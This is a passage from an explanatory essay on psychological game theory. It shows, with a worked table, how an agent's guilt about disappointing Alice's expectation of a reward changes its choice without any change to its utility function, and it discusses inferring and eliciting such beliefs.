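So far, Alice's expectations have mattered to the agent only because they affect what she does. People also care about expectations for their own sake. For example, someone may not mind skipping a party unless the host was counting on them. In 1989, John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced psychological games to cover such cases. In these games, a player's utility can depend on what players believe about each other's beliefs, as well as on what they do. *Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009) reports the trio's argument that traditional game theory is poorly equipped for people whose motivation depends directly on beliefs. According to *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2022), economists can use psychological games to study reciprocity, self-esteem and concern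 for one's image.

Suppose the agent feels guilty about disappointing Alice. Let b be the agent's estimate of how likely Alice thought a reward was when she moved. Withholding the reward is now worth 3 − 2b, and giving it is still worth 2.

| How strongly the agent thinks Alice expects a reward (b) | Withholding | Giving the reward | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | Withholds |
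| 0.25 | 2.5 | 2 | Withholds |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 2 | Gives the reward |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Gives the reward |

The agent switches from withholding to rewarding when b passes 0.5, but its utility function stays the same. An observer who saw it withhold from one person and reward another might think its preferences had changed, when it had only formed a different belief about what the second person expected. The agent cares whether Alice expected a reward, so a full description of the outcomes has to distinguish "no reward, Alice expected one" from "no reward, Alice expected nothing". In the original promise game, the agent didn't care about this difference.

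The agent can infer what Alice expects from her choice to play Nice. She expects to do better by playing Nice than Mean only if b, the chance she assigns to a reward, is above 1/2. If the agent believes that she chose deliberately and rationally, it can conclude that b is above 1/2, so it rewards her. If Alice foresees this, she has good reason to play Nice. But if the agent would take Nice for a mistake by someone who expected no reward, it would not reward her, and if Alice predicted that, she would play Mean.

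Like someone who hates breaking her word, this agent would refuse a court's offer to release it if it still thought Alice had been counting on the reward. But it would withhold the reward if it learnt that she had never expected one and had played Nice by mistake.

Lotteries with stated probabilities are also harder to use here. To find out how the agent ranks withholding when b is 0.2, we would have to get it to actually believe that Alice's expectation is that low. Asking it to imagine this may not be enough, because people can be bad at predicting how guilty they would feel. We can therefore tell a change in the agent's belief about Alice's expectations from a change in its attitude towards disappointing her only if we can find out that belief separately.

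In this model, guilt is part of what the agent wants, and the agent still maximises expected utility. *Psychological game theory* (2022), a news article from Bocconi University, notes that work in the field still assumes rational players, although anger and anxiety can interfere with people's thinking. If the agent withheld the reward in anger and regretted it a minute later, the model wouldn't determine whether the agent's utility function had briefly changed or the agent had failed to act on it.
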